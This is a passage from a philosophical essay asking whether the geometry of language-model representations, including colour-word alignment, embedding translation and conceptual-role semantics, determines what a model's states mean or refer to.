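We could find out which of two disagreeing models is right by comparing the distances between each network's states with the relations among the things themselves. If the states for red, orange and blue form the same pattern as the colours do, perhaps that pattern connects the states to the colours.

### Second-order resemblance

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that internal states resemble things in the world through their relations to one another. The state for a square need not be square, any more than a list of 1,600 numbers needs to look like Paris, but it should be more closely related to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a taste. They called this second-order isomorphism, and many later writers use the looser term "second-order resemblance". In their experiment, people judged how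 alike the shapes of fifteen American states were, once from the names alone and once from outline drawings. The two sets of judgements largely agreed, so memory had preserved relations among the shapes, in whatever form it stored them.

Shimon Edelman developed the idea for vision in a 1998 paper, "Representation is representation of similarities". He argued that a visual system can represent a new shape by its similarity to a few familiar ones. An unfamiliar animal might score 0.8 for horse, 0.5 for giraffe and 0.1 for car, and these three numbers locate it relative to the familiar shapes without copying its outline.

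A structural correspondence makes this precise. Let V be a set of internal states with a relation R, and W a set of things with a relation S. A function f assigns a thing in W to each state in V. It is a homomorphism if R(u, v) always implies S(f(u), f(v)). It is an isomorphism if S(f(u), f(v)) also always implies R(u, v), and each thing in W is assigned to exactly one state in V.

Suppose R is "lies within distance 1 of" and S is "looks much like". A language model may have separate but close states for "gray" and "grey". A function that assigns the same colour to both can be a homomorphism but not an isomorphism. Homomorphisms are also easy to find. If f assigns grey to every state in the network, it is a homomorphism whatever R is, because grey looks like itself. A stricter condition is that the distance between f(u) and f(v) always equals the distance between u and v multiplied by some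 fixed positive number. Real networks meet this condition only approximately, and representational similarity analysis is one way to measure how closely.

### Colour words and colours

Colour suits such a test because there is a standard map, CIELAB, of how people perceive differences between colours. It has one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared this map with the embeddings of colour words in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models trained only on text. To place the words on the map, they used a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour chips. They put each of the 18 most common words at the average position of the chips that people gave that name.

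They then checked whether the model and CIELAB ranked pairs of colours in the same order of similarity. Their score, Kendall's tau, is the share of comparisons on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. With words taken from sentences on the web, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA scored 0.26 and 0.25. A score of 0.26 means the rankings agreed on about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The match disappeared when they shuffled the colours. fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, so much of the match did not need a large model. The match was also coarse, since BERT and CIELAB both put violet near purple, lavender and pink, but their orderings within such groups did not consistently agree.

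A second test looked far more impressive but is weaker evidence than the modest result from distances. Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from the word vectors to CIELAB positions, and it explained about 75 percentage points more of the variation than a map fitted to shuffled colours. But the input for each chip was a mixture of at most 18 word vectors, weighted by how many people had used each word. A linear map can generally send 18 vectors with as many entries as BERT's to any 18 points, so even meaningless vectors, one per word, could probably score well. Shuffling the colours among the chips does not control for this.

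Later results depend on how the researchers present the colours. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) gave LLaMA-3-8B hex codes, such as #9B081A, which state the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour. They found that the model's states formed a circle much like the human colour wheel, which was clearest in the early-middle layers and faded afterwards. A model that can read the code has information about the colour that the word "maroon" does not state, so the circle need not come from the way people use colour words.

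*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) used thousands of human-written descriptions. Across six models, alignment with CIELAB, measured by centred kernel alignment, mostly lay between 0 and 0.2, and on the two large collections it fell by about 80% by the last layer. Descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "bright red", reached between 0.31 and 0.41 at their best layer, while those without one, such as "dull teal", stayed at or below 0.10. Loyola and colleagues place the peak in early to intermediate layers. But in a control with smaller samples, three of five models peaked at layer 0, the input embedding table, before the model had processed any context.

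In the same models, the arrangement of colours matched more closely between languages than it matched CIELAB. Average scores between languages ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0, depending on the model, and from 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the geometry of colour is partly universal across languages but not strongly perceptual. That may be right, but the comparison is biased towards agreement between languages. Both sets of states come from one model, and the words that produce them can share fragments, which could raise the score whether or not the model has learned anything about colours.

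Outside colour, the match with human judgement can be closer. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had LLaMA3-70B derive concepts from descriptions. Similarities between the resulting states had a rank correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs. These similarities also predicted which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out 52% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. Text alone can evidently teach a model a good deal about which things people find alike.

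### Does the pattern pick out its objects?

Suppose four states lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, and the distances among red, yellow, green and blue, in that order round the square, match theirs perfectly. Of the 24 ways to assign the four colours to the four states, eight preserve every distance, because red can go to any of the four corners, yellow must go to one of the two corners beside it, and green and blue then have one place each. One of the eight swaps red and green and leaves yellow and blue where they were. If the states represent the colours in one of these eight ways, we cannot tell which from the distances.

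A triangle with three unequal sides has no such symmetry. In the small colour network whose states for red, yellow and green were 3, 4 and 5 apart, only one of the six possible assignments of colours to states preserves the distances. Two would preserve them if two sides were equal, and all six would if all three sides were equal. An irregular pattern can therefore determine which colour goes with which state.

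The distances between the three states determine which state matches which colour, but only after someone has chosen colours as the things to match. Three villages 3, 4 and 5 kilometres apart fit the same states just as well, and also in exactly one way. The triangle's unequal sides rule out swapping red and green, but they don't show whether the states represent colours or villages.

### Newman's objection

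A real network has thousands of states, and it is unlikely that any group of villages has the same distances between them. But in 1928 the mathematician Max Newman explained why a large number of states does not help by itself. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. Newman replied that any collection of things can have any structure, provided it has the right number of members.

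His argument uses the logician's notion of a relation, on which any set of pairs counts as a relation. We can assign a spoon, a river and the Moon to the three states, one to each, and define the "gap" between two of these things as the distance between their states. The gaps are then 3, 4 and 5, as required. The same method works for any number of states. So if we say only that some things stand in relations that share the network's structure, we have said no more than that there are enough things. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

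The best reply is that gaps are not a genuine relation. Nothing about the spoon and the river makes them 3 apart, whereas villages are some distance apart and colours do look more or less alike. Philosophers who base content on structural correspondence usually accept a restriction of this kind, and many also require exploitation, which means that the system's success depends on its use of the correspondence. The restriction excludes the spoon, but it requires us to say which relation among the things counts, and so in what respect we are comparing them, and we cannot determine that from the distances between states.

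Genuine relations can also share a pattern of distances. The positions of pixels and the looks of animals did so in the experiments by Dujmović and colleagues, so excluding invented relations would still leave at least two candidates for what those networks' states represent.

### Putnam's permutations

Hilary Putnam extended the problem from structures to whole languages in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Let π be a rule that exchanges Paris and Lyon and leaves everything else unchanged. We can reinterpret "Paris" as a name for Lyon and "Lyon" as a name for Paris, and adjust every predicate to compensate. "Is the capital of France" is now true of a thing x if π(x) is the capital of France. Lyon satisfies this new predicate, because π(Lyon) is Paris. So "Paris is the capital of France" stays true, and every other sentence also keeps its truth value.

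Even perfect outputs from a language model would therefore not remove the ambiguity. We could adjust the relation that the distances are supposed to mirror the same way we adjust the predicates. A model whose sentences were all true and whose distances all matched that relation would then still fit an interpretation on which its state for Paris is about Lyon.

"Paris" refers to Paris and not to Lyon, and the natural explanation is that people's use of the word traces back to Paris. Putnam replied that this explanation is just more theory, so we can reinterpret its words too, including "cause" and "refer". Philosophers such as Michael Devitt and David Lewis objected that he had mistaken the proposal. If reference depends on causes, it depends on what actually caused the use of the word, not on which sentences about causation are true under some interpretation. This objection seems right, and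 it defends ordinary reference against Putnam's argument. But the pattern of distances still fits both cities, so what excludes Lyon is the causal history or, on Lewis's view, the fact that some properties are more natural than others.

### Matching two systems without labels

Newman and Putnam are concerned with what a pattern could fit in principle, but in practice internal relations can identify a surprising amount. In 2002 Robert Goldstone and Brian Rogosky tested this with a program called ABSURDIST. They created a set of artificial concepts as points in a space and made a noisy copy of the set. The program had to match each concept to its copy using only the distances within each set.

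The program kept a score for each possible pairing of concepts. A pairing gained support from another if the distances between their concepts matched in the two systems, and lost support to competing pairings that used one of the same concepts. After many rounds, the strongest pairings formed the translation. The program did well with little noise and worse as the noise increased. A little outside information about some pairs also improved the rest of the translation. Because one system was a copy of the other, a correct answer was guaranteed to exist.

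Brett Roads and Bradley Love applied the idea to real data in 2020. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026), a survey with a philosophical argument, describes their method. Roads and Love obtained one set of embeddings from text and others from how things occur together in images and sound recordings. They scored a proposed mapping between two sets by correlating the similarities between concepts in one set with the similarities between their counterparts in the other. The signal grew stronger as they included more concepts, partly because ten concepts have only 45 distances between them but a hundred have 4,950, so a wrong mapping is less likely to fit them all by accident.

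Scoring a mapping is easier than finding one, because even ten concepts allow more than 3.6 million mappings. Ramidi and Scharp also report work by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched vision models to language models without paired examples. For ten categories they could check every mapping, and the best one was up to 100% correct. A classifier they built for CIFAR-10 pictures with a faster search method was right 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

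### Ninety-three colours

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, tried this with colours. They had asked 426 people with typical colour vision to rate how different 93 colours look from one another. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the same ratings, giving each colour as a hex code. An algorithm then removed the labels and searched for the pairing of colours that best matched the two tables of distances. They ran it 500 times from different starting points and kept the pairing with the smallest mismatch.

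| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Rank correlation, labels known | Colours matched correctly, labels removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB (amounts of red, green and blue) | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Random pairing would match about 1% of the colours correctly. The correlations for GPT-4 and CIELAB differ little, but GPT-4's structure correctly matches nearly every colour and CIELAB's matches almost none. A high correlation can therefore come from broad groups of colours without fixing the place of each colour. The GPT-4 result also suggests that the human arrangement of colours is less regular than a square, since a strong symmetry would have allowed wrong pairings that fit equally well.

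These are ratings the models gave in answer to prompts, not distances between their internal states. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) cites a study more relevant to internal distances, in which Wickramanayaka and Oizumi used the same kind of matching on sixteen networks. CLIP, which learns from images with captions, came closest to the fine detail of human judgements.

Kawakita and colleagues also collected ratings from 257 people with red-green colour blindness. When they matched these with the ratings from people with typical vision, only 7.5% of the colours paired correctly. Both groups had looked at the same 93 colours, so two sets of ratings can be about the same things even when their patterns don't match.

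### Translating between text-embedding spaces

The largest experiment of this kind used models that turn a whole passage of text into one vector. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, imagined an attacker who steals a database of such vectors but has neither the texts nor the model that produced the vectors. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate the vectors into the space of a model the attacker has.

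For each pair of models, one model embedded a million passages from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers, and the other embedded a separate million, so the translator never received the same passage in both spaces. The translator was trained against a second network, which was trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones. The translator also had to return a vector close to its starting point after translating it into the other space and back, and to keep the relations between pairs of vectors consistent.

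To test a translation, Jha and colleagues compared the translated vector with the real vectors of 8,192 passages, and counted a success if the nearest one belonged to the right passage. Across twenty combinations of source and target model, the success rate ranged from 82% to 100%. Six of these combinations were among three BERT-based models, whose vectors matched at least 99% of the time without translation. In the other fourteen, untranslated vectors almost never matched. Standard matching algorithms also failed in these fourteen cases, even though they received vectors for exactly the same passages from both models. The best of them, which compares distances as Kawakita and colleagues did, had a success rate of about 0%.

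The translators were also tested on kinds of text they had not been trained on. The table gives the success rate for three translations, with the average cosine similarity between the translated vector and the correct one in brackets.

| Translation | Queries and Wikipedia | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% (0.80) | 99% (0.74) | 60% (0.74) |
| GTR to GTE | 93% (0.87) | 96% (0.85) | 12% (0.84) |
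| GTR to E5 | 84% (0.83) | 53% (0.80) | 1% (0.82) |

In the last row, success on medical records fell to 1% while the cosine hardly changed. The translated vectors were still about as near to the correct ones, but some other record was usually nearer. Medical records probably resemble each other closely, so a translation must be more exact to pick out the right one.

Training was also unreliable, and Jha and colleagues selected the best of several attempts. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced the method with a more stable one that needs about 60,000 vectors instead of two million. The new method groups the vectors in each space into clusters, measures the cosines between cluster centres, and looks for the pairing of clusters that makes the two tables of cosines agree best. It then uses this rough match to fit a linear map that is close to a rotation, and refines the map. Dar reports results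 that match or beat those of vec2vec. Rotations preserve all distances, so the success of a near-rotation is good evidence that the spaces have nearly the same shape, at least for the texts tested.

### Who supplied the candidates?

In all these experiments, the researchers had already ensured that the two systems covered the same things. Goldstone and Rogosky copied one system from the other. Kawakita and colleagues used the same 93 colours on both sides. Jha and colleagues used different passages but drew both sets from one collection. They also assume that the attacker knows the hidden documents are texts in a particular language. Dar explicitly requires the sentences behind the two sets of vectors to come from the same distribution.

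A matching algorithm pairs the items in two sets, but it does not establish that the sets belong together. Given 93 colours and 93 musical notes, it would return the best pairing it could find. A poor fit would be a warning that the sets don't belong together. In the comparison with GPT-4, pairings with less remaining mismatch tended to have more colours right, so a researcher could try colours, notes and villages in turn and keep whichever fitted best. That would be reasonable evidence about what the states represent, but the researcher would still be choosing from a list, and Newman's recipe can add a rival with a perfect fit to any list. We leave the spoon, the river and the Moon off the list because they had nothing to do with how the network came to have its states.

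Translating vectors out of one embedding space also just puts them in another. The attacker can learn something from the translated vectors because they are now in the space of a model the attacker can run on any text, so they can be compared with the vectors of known texts. As when researchers label a vector by its neighbours, the interpretation has to come from something other than the vectors' positions.

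### Ramidi and Scharp on shared geometry and meaning

Ramidi and Scharp argue that shared geometry has larger consequences for meaning. Their Representational Alignment Hypothesis holds that embeddings from text, images, sound and brain recordings have a common structure, even when trained independently. They reject the further claim, which they attribute to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that this structure reveals the fundamental nature of reality. One of their reasons is that dragons don't exist, yet "dragon" has much the same place in English and Portuguese embeddings, near the words for serpent and monster.

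Ramidi and Scharp explain the shared structure by its causes. People who write about a hike use "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together because they meet these things together, and photographs of hikes show the same combinations. Patterns in the world as people experience it produce similar patterns in words and pixels, and training turns both into similar geometry. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that this could solve the grounding problem. On this view, a model's words have their meanings because the right causes connect the patterns among them to patterns among things.

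Ramidi and Scharp apply this to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages, but supposedly never understands them, because it has never seen what they describe. Ramidi and Scharp reply that an octopus with a camera could make embeddings of its pictures, search for a transformation between these and the islanders' words, and so learn what a coconut looks like without having seen one.

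This is plausible if the pictures and the messages overlap enough. An octopus that films only fish might find no useful match with talk of coconuts and catapults. More importantly, Ramidi and Scharp's procedure is conditional on the octopus knowing what the vectors in one space refer to and knowing the transformation. It can then learn what the vectors in the other space refer to. The pictures are connected to the world because light from real objects reached the camera, and the octopus uses the shared geometry to extend that connection to the words. The example is a good reason to think that a system could discover reference through shared structure, but the initial connection to the world comes from the camera.

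The dragon example is also a problem for any stronger claim. If "dragon" and "serpent" can both have stable places in a shared geometry when only "serpent" refers to real animals, then a stable place does not determine whether a word refers to anything. Ramidi and Scharp accept that some words need not be about the world, as long as they belong to a system with the right history. This history distinguishes "dragon" from "serpent", and the geometry is one of its effects.

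They also raise three doubts about how universal the structure is. Similar training methods might impose it on unrelated data. It might reflect human brains and senses, since people build cameras and microphones to suit their eyes and ears. Or it might be peculiar to life on Earth. The first doubt matters most for content, because an alignment that came from the training method would not be evidence about the world. This doubt is harder to dismiss because Gröger and colleagues found that much of the apparent agreement between vision and language models disappears after a correction for chance. The other two doubts would limit how far the structure extends, but a word for a colour that only humans can see may still refer to that colour.

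The remaining proposal is a causal theory in which patterns of co-occurrence are part of the causal route from things to words. Such a theory could explain why nearness is informative, and it excludes Newman's spoon. But it depends heavily on the patterns arising "in the right way", and Ramidi and Scharp offer only a sketch of what that means. Mountains and trails occur together, which explains why their words are close, but not why one word means mountains and the other means trails. The sketch also faces the disjunction problem, since some of the texts that shaped a model's state for "dog" come from people who mistook a horse for a dog in poor light.

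## Conceptual role accounts of meaning

"Mountain" and "trail" lie close together in representation space because people use them together, but we draw different inferences from them. If a hiker has reached the top of the mountain, we infer that she is high up. If she has lost the trail, we infer that she may need help. Perhaps a state means "mountain" because of the inferences it takes part in, rather than its position or causes. Philosophers call this view conceptual role semantics.

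### How far a role extends

In *Semantics, conceptual role*, the philosopher Ned Block (1998) explains that on conceptual role accounts, a representation's meaning is its role in the cognitive life of whoever has it, for example in perception, thought and decision-making. An older idea holds that a word's meaning is its use among people, and these accounts extend it to the use of symbols inside a brain or a computer. A role includes what a thought would cause in other circumstances as well as what it does cause. It excludes effects unrelated to meaning. For example, if happy thoughts strengthen the immune system, that effect is not part of their meaning.

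Logical words are the clearest case of meaning based on conceptual role. In an example from Chalmers's *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* (2021), a mental symbol AND picks out conjunction if accepting P and accepting Q together lead to accepting P AND Q, and accepting P AND Q leads to accepting P and accepting Q. Ordinary concepts have roles too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, to have the concept of a vixen is to be prepared to infer "x is a vixen" from "x is a female fox", and "x is a mammal" from "x is a vixen".

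Supporters disagree about whether a concept's role includes its connections to the outside world. Gilbert Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) conceptual role semantics*, includes them. For him, the role of the concept red includes being normally triggered by red things and guiding people's hands to ripe tomatoes. Block's own version, in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986), limits the role to what happens inside the body and leaves outside causes to a separate part of the theory. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, identifies an expression's meaning with its role in the complete system of expressions. A computer could have such a system without seeing or touching anything.

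A language model that only reads and writes text could have roles of Rapaport's kind, but it has no counterpart to seeing a tomato or picking one. On Harman's version, "red" therefore has at most part of the role in such a model that it has for us. It has more of that role in a model that also takes images or controls a robot.

### Piantadosi and Hill's case for language models

The best-known argument that language models have meanings of this kind is in Piantadosi and Hill's *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). Bender and Koller had imagined an octopus that learns to imitate islanders' messages but could not pick out a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill reply that this argument assumes reference is the key to meaning. We understand "justice", which has no obvious referent, and "aphid-sized accordion", though nobody has ever built one.

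Their main example is the postage stamp. We can imagine stamps made of glass, stamps too small to see, or scents that intelligent ants put on their letters. Nobody who learned the term considered all these possibilities, so they cannot have learned a list of referents. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. This ties the concept to those of payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards became a new form of payment, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

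If conceptual role accounts are right, the meaning of a system's internal states depends on how they relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we cannot tell which meanings a model has from its architecture, training data or training task, so we have to examine how its internal states relate. They also explain how a model could learn these relations from text. People's concepts guided what they wrote, so the text carries traces of those concepts, much as we can work out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements because gravity produced them.

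Much of their evidence comes from vector geometry. They cite studies in which word vectors solved analogies, matched people's judgements of similarity, and lined up between languages without a dictionary. In one, by Grand and colleagues, the vectors placed things along scales such as small to big and safe to dangerous. They also cite Abdou and colleagues, who found a match between colour words and perceived colours. They add that the resemblance to human data has grown as models have improved. They think models capture human meaning only in part, and that sight and action would enrich it. They count reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role, relevant to some concepts but not others.

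The stamp example shows that people can have a concept without knowing everything it applies to, but not that reference is optional for "stamp". Paying, attaching and delivering matter because they determine which things are stamps. Similarity between vectors also leaves out part of a concept's role. A stamp goes on a letter, not the other way round, so the two concepts have different roles, but the similarity between their vectors would be the same in either direction.

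### Where distance and role come apart

If something is a dog, it is an animal, but an animal need not be a dog. Distance is symmetric, so no rule of the form "infer y from x if they are close enough" can allow the inference from "dog" to "animal" without also allowing the reverse. The same problem arises for nearly every inference from a kind to a broader kind.

A second difficulty concerns opposites. "Hot" and "cold" fit many of the same gaps, as in "the bath is too ___", so a method that places words by their contexts tends to put them close together. This nearness can reflect the part of their roles that they share, since each word implies that the bath has a temperature and that someone might adjust the taps. But it does not show where their roles conflict, as when "the bath is hot" rules out "the bath is cold".

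Two models built by Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, place words close together that play different roles in reasoning. The first counts which words occur near each other in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*. In that model, "know" has a cosine similarity of 0.933 with "think", although "she knows it is raining" implies that it is raining and "she thinks it is raining" does not. "Know" is even closer to "it", at 0.943, and hardly anyone would say that those two words play similar roles in reasoning. The second model was built from Wikipedia using Word2vec, a method that trains a small network to predict missing words. There the neighbours of "can" include "must" (0.894) and "might" (0.841), although an engineer who hears that a bridge might collapse will act differently from one who hears that it must.

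These are older models with one vector per word, and a modern model's later layers may well separate "must" from "might". But distance is symmetric however good the vectors are. Two spaces can even have all the same distances and cosines while their inferences run in opposite directions. Suppose a small network has three states and infers by the rule that x supports y if every entry of x is at least as large as the matching entry of y.

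| | Original vectors | All signs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| "animal" | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |
| "dog" | (1, 1, 0) | (−1, −1, 0) |
| "cat" | (1, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, −1) |
| Inferences under the rule | dog to animal, cat to animal | animal to dog, animal to cat |

Reversing the signs of all the vectors' coordinates changes no Euclidean distance, dot product or cosine, but it reverses every inference. Reversing the rule as well restores the original inferences. So the role of "dog" depends on both its vector and the rule the network applies to it, and the distances determine neither.

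### Directions and transformations

A supporter of vector geometry can reply that spaces contain directions as well as distances. The offset from one vector to another, found by subtracting the first from the second, has a length and a direction. In the standard example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The distance between "king" and "queen" is the same both ways, but the offset from "king" to "queen" is the negative of the offset back. The scales that Grand and colleagues found also have a direction. If "elephant" lies further along the line from small to big than "mouse", that order fits "an elephant is bigger than a mouse" and not the reverse.

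This is a good reply, though an offset need not correspond to an inference. In a model that Grindrod and colleagues built from twentieth-century novels, "coffee" minus "gray" plus "grey" gave "tea". The offset reflected the difference between American and British writing, but people don't infer "tea" from "coffee" on that basis.

A single offset also cannot represent the relation between a kind and its broader kinds. Suppose adding v to any word's vector gave the vector of every broader kind it belongs to. Then "dog" + v would be both "mammal" and "animal", so those two would have the same vector. Since "mammal" + v is also "animal", v would have to be zero, and "dog" would have that vector too. Setting entries to zero, instead of adding an offset, avoids this problem. In the table's original vectors, setting the last two entries to zero turns "dog" and "cat" into "animal" and leaves "animal"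 unchanged. This works in only one direction, because (1, 0, 0) does not show which entry to restore.

Geometry in this broader sense can therefore record the asymmetries that distance loses. But a state's role consists of what the state does, and the offset between two vectors can be calculated even if the network never uses it. The offset is part of a state's role only if later processing responds to it. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, cites experiments in which language models use offsets to draw inferences. In such cases, the use of the offset would ground the state's content, and nearness would be at best a sign of that content.

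### Does every change alter every meaning?

If a state's content depends on all its relations to other states, one new relation changes the content of the states it connects. Those states help determine the content of others, so the change spreads. In the extreme version, which the philosopher Peter Pagin calls the total change thesis, any change in a language changes all of it. This holism is behind Fodor and Lepore's example of Nebraska and Guadalajara, and makes it hard to see how people with different beliefs could communicate.

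One response is to count only some relations as part of a word's meaning. The meaning of "vixen" would then include being female but not living in the suburbs of Bristol. But this requires distinguishing inferences that belong to a word's meaning from those that merely report facts about the world, and Quine persuaded many philosophers that there is no principled line between them.

Grindrod and colleagues accept that distributional models, which represent each word by the words it occurs with, are holistic, and ask how much word meanings change in them. They distinguish absolute change, in a word's position, from differential change, in its relative distances to other words. Rotating the space changes words' positions but not the distances between them, so they think only differential change could threaten communication. They then enlarged the text each model was built from and compared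 each word's nearest neighbours before and after.

They added a Hemingway story set in a café, just under 1,500 words long, to the 522,000 words of Stein's novel. They also added the whole *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (21 million words) to a sample of 372,194 Wikipedia articles (about 143 million words).

| Word | Uses in the first text | Uses in the added text | Nearest neighbours afterwards |
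|---|---|---|---|
| know | 1,405 | 3 | the same nine, in the same order |
| glass | 2 | 5 | all nine replaced |
| can | not reported | not reported | the same ten, with the last two swapped |
| atomism | 9 | 662 | seven of ten remained |

Every cosine similarity for "know" changed slightly; its similarity to "understand", for example, rose from 0.9523 to 0.9528. The words near "glass" changed from "chandeliers" and "prisms" to "saucer", "waiter" and "table", because Hemingway's characters drink from glasses. Grindrod and colleagues conclude that a word's stability is roughly proportional to how often and how consistently people use it, and that models become more stable as their texts grow. They regard the remaining instability as a virtue, since a model of meaning should reflect changes like that of "awful", which once meant awe-inspiring.

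This is encouraging for holists, but it comes from only four words. Grindrod and colleagues point out that word2vec starts from random weights, so two runs on the same text give different vectors. They report only one model for each collection, so it is unclear how much of the change in "atomism" came from the added philosophy texts and how much from chance. Stable neighbours can also be uninformative. The nearest neighbour of "atomism" was "hermeneutics", the theory of interpretation, both before and after the texts were added. One of its new neighbours was "stoics", even though the Stoics rejected atomism.

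A critic can also ask how similar two people's meanings must be for them to understand each other. Grindrod and colleagues offer two answers. The first is that understanding may come in degrees. For example, a guest who says he likes peas may be served marrowfat peas and discover a difference in meaning that had gone unnoticed. The second is that there may be a threshold, which we could find only by studying when people complain of misunderstanding. Both are reasonable accounts of communication, but the second takes its standard from people's reactions rather than from the model's geometry.

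Grindrod and colleagues set aside another possibility, that a word's meaning determines its distribution rather than the reverse. People would then write "glass" near "waiter" because the word refers to things that waiters carry. If so, the experiments would measure how stable the evidence of meaning is as text accumulates, and would have no bearing on whether distances ground meaning.

### Twin Earth

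Even a perfectly stable role might not determine what a word refers to. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical composition, XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth both call the local liquid "water". They believe the same things about it, including that it falls as rain, quenches thirst and puts out fires. Putnam held that the man's word refers to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. If the man were carried to Twin Earth and called a glass of XYZ "water", he would be mistaken, although he could not tell from anything in his head.

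The case carries over to networks. Suppose a laboratory on each planet trains the same network from the same random start, on texts that match letter for letter and contain no chemistry. The two networks end up with the same weights, so they have the same distances and directions in representation space and can draw the same inferences. If their words refer to anything, one network's "water" refers to H₂O and the other's to XYZ. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) similarly imagine English*, a language with the grammar of English but a wildly different interpretation, and observe that a model trained on it would plausibly learn the same weights as one trained on English.

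Harman can distinguish the two networks because his roles include the liquids at the far end of the causal chain. The difference lies only in those liquids, since the internal roles are the same on both planets.

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, cite Noam Chomsky and Paul Pietroski among the critics of Putnam's verdict. Chomsky pointed out that a cup of water becomes tea when someone dips a tea bag into it, while tap water with the same impurities is still water. What we call "water" therefore depends on our interests as well as chemistry. Putnam held that "water" had always referred to the same substance, which people later discovered was H₂O. In Piantadosi and Hill's account, that discovery enriched the concept and even changed what the word referred to.

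On Piantadosi and Hill's account, one could say that in 1750 "water" covered any liquid that behaved like water, on both planets. This position is coherent, but it implies that the traveller who calls XYZ "water" has made no mistake, and that later chemists would be wrong to say he had. Anyone who thinks he was wrong all along needs something besides the word's role in his thinking to determine whether he used it correctly.

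### Two-factor theories

Block responded with a two-factor theory of meaning. One factor is an expression's role inside the head, which explains how a person reasons and behaves. The other is its relation to the world, which determines reference and truth. The two men on the two planets behave alike because their words have the same role, but the words refer to different things because they are related to different worlds. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but the expressions had different roles for ancient astronomers, who could therefore believe that one was bright without believing it of the other.

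If the two factors in meaning, inferential role and truth conditions, can each vary while the other stays fixed, neither determines the other, and distance in representation space can at most contribute to inferential role. Fodor and Lepore challenged theories with two independent factors by asking what prevents an expression from having the inferential role of "4 is prime" and the truth conditions of "water is wet". Such a theory has to explain why these mismatches do not occur. The natural explanation is that the factors have a common history, since people reason about water as they do largely because they have dealt with water. A language model has this history only through other people's writing, and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough.

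### Do a model's words refer?

Søgaard sorts the debate into five positions. He uses "inferential semantics" for relations between expressions and "referential semantics" for the relation between expressions and things.

- Models have syntax and no semantics at all. Søgaard places John Searle and Bender and Koller here.
- Models have inferential semantics only, as Piantadosi and Hill hold.
- Models also refer, because their internal structure resembles the structure of things. Søgaard defended this in earlier work.
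- Models also refer, because they belong to chains of communication that lead back to things. This is the view of Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen.
- Only chatbots that have learned from human feedback refer, as Patrick Butlin argued in 2021.

Mandelkern and Linzen, as Baggio and Murphy summarise them, give the example of Luke, who texts that Peano proved arithmetic to be incomplete. Luke knows nothing else about Giuseppe Peano, and his claim is false because Kurt Gödel proved it, but it is still a claim about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same letters in the sand, they would not have said anything. Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from a community that used it for Peano. A model's training text comes from the same community, so its words can refer for the same reason, whatever information it encodes about him. On this view, the geometry of the model's states is irrelevant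 to what "Peano" refers to.

Baggio and Murphy answer that this works only for a narrow class of words. Names and terms for natural kinds, such as "water", may have histories that lead back to a thing, but "democracy" and "love" seem to lead back to concepts, and what "here" refers to depends on where the speaker is. They also object that models process tokens, which are often not words. One tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and "lessness" has no history of referring to anything. This second objection is weaker, because Luke typed his message one letter at a time and could still refer to Peano, even though the letter P has no history of referring to him.

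Their deeper objection is that words don't refer by themselves; people use them to refer, and facts about the mind must explain how. Søgaard groups Baggio and Murphy with Piantadosi and Hill, but Baggio and Murphy are more pessimistic about models, which they think lack the cognitive systems that give most words their meaning. They still want to be able to call a model's biography of Peano true or false, so they suggest treating the characters a chatbot plays, rather than the model itself, as members of the linguistic community. That would let us take "electron" in a summary of physics papers as referring to electrons. But it is hard to see how a character could be a member when the system that produces it is not, unless treating it as one is only a useful way to read the text.

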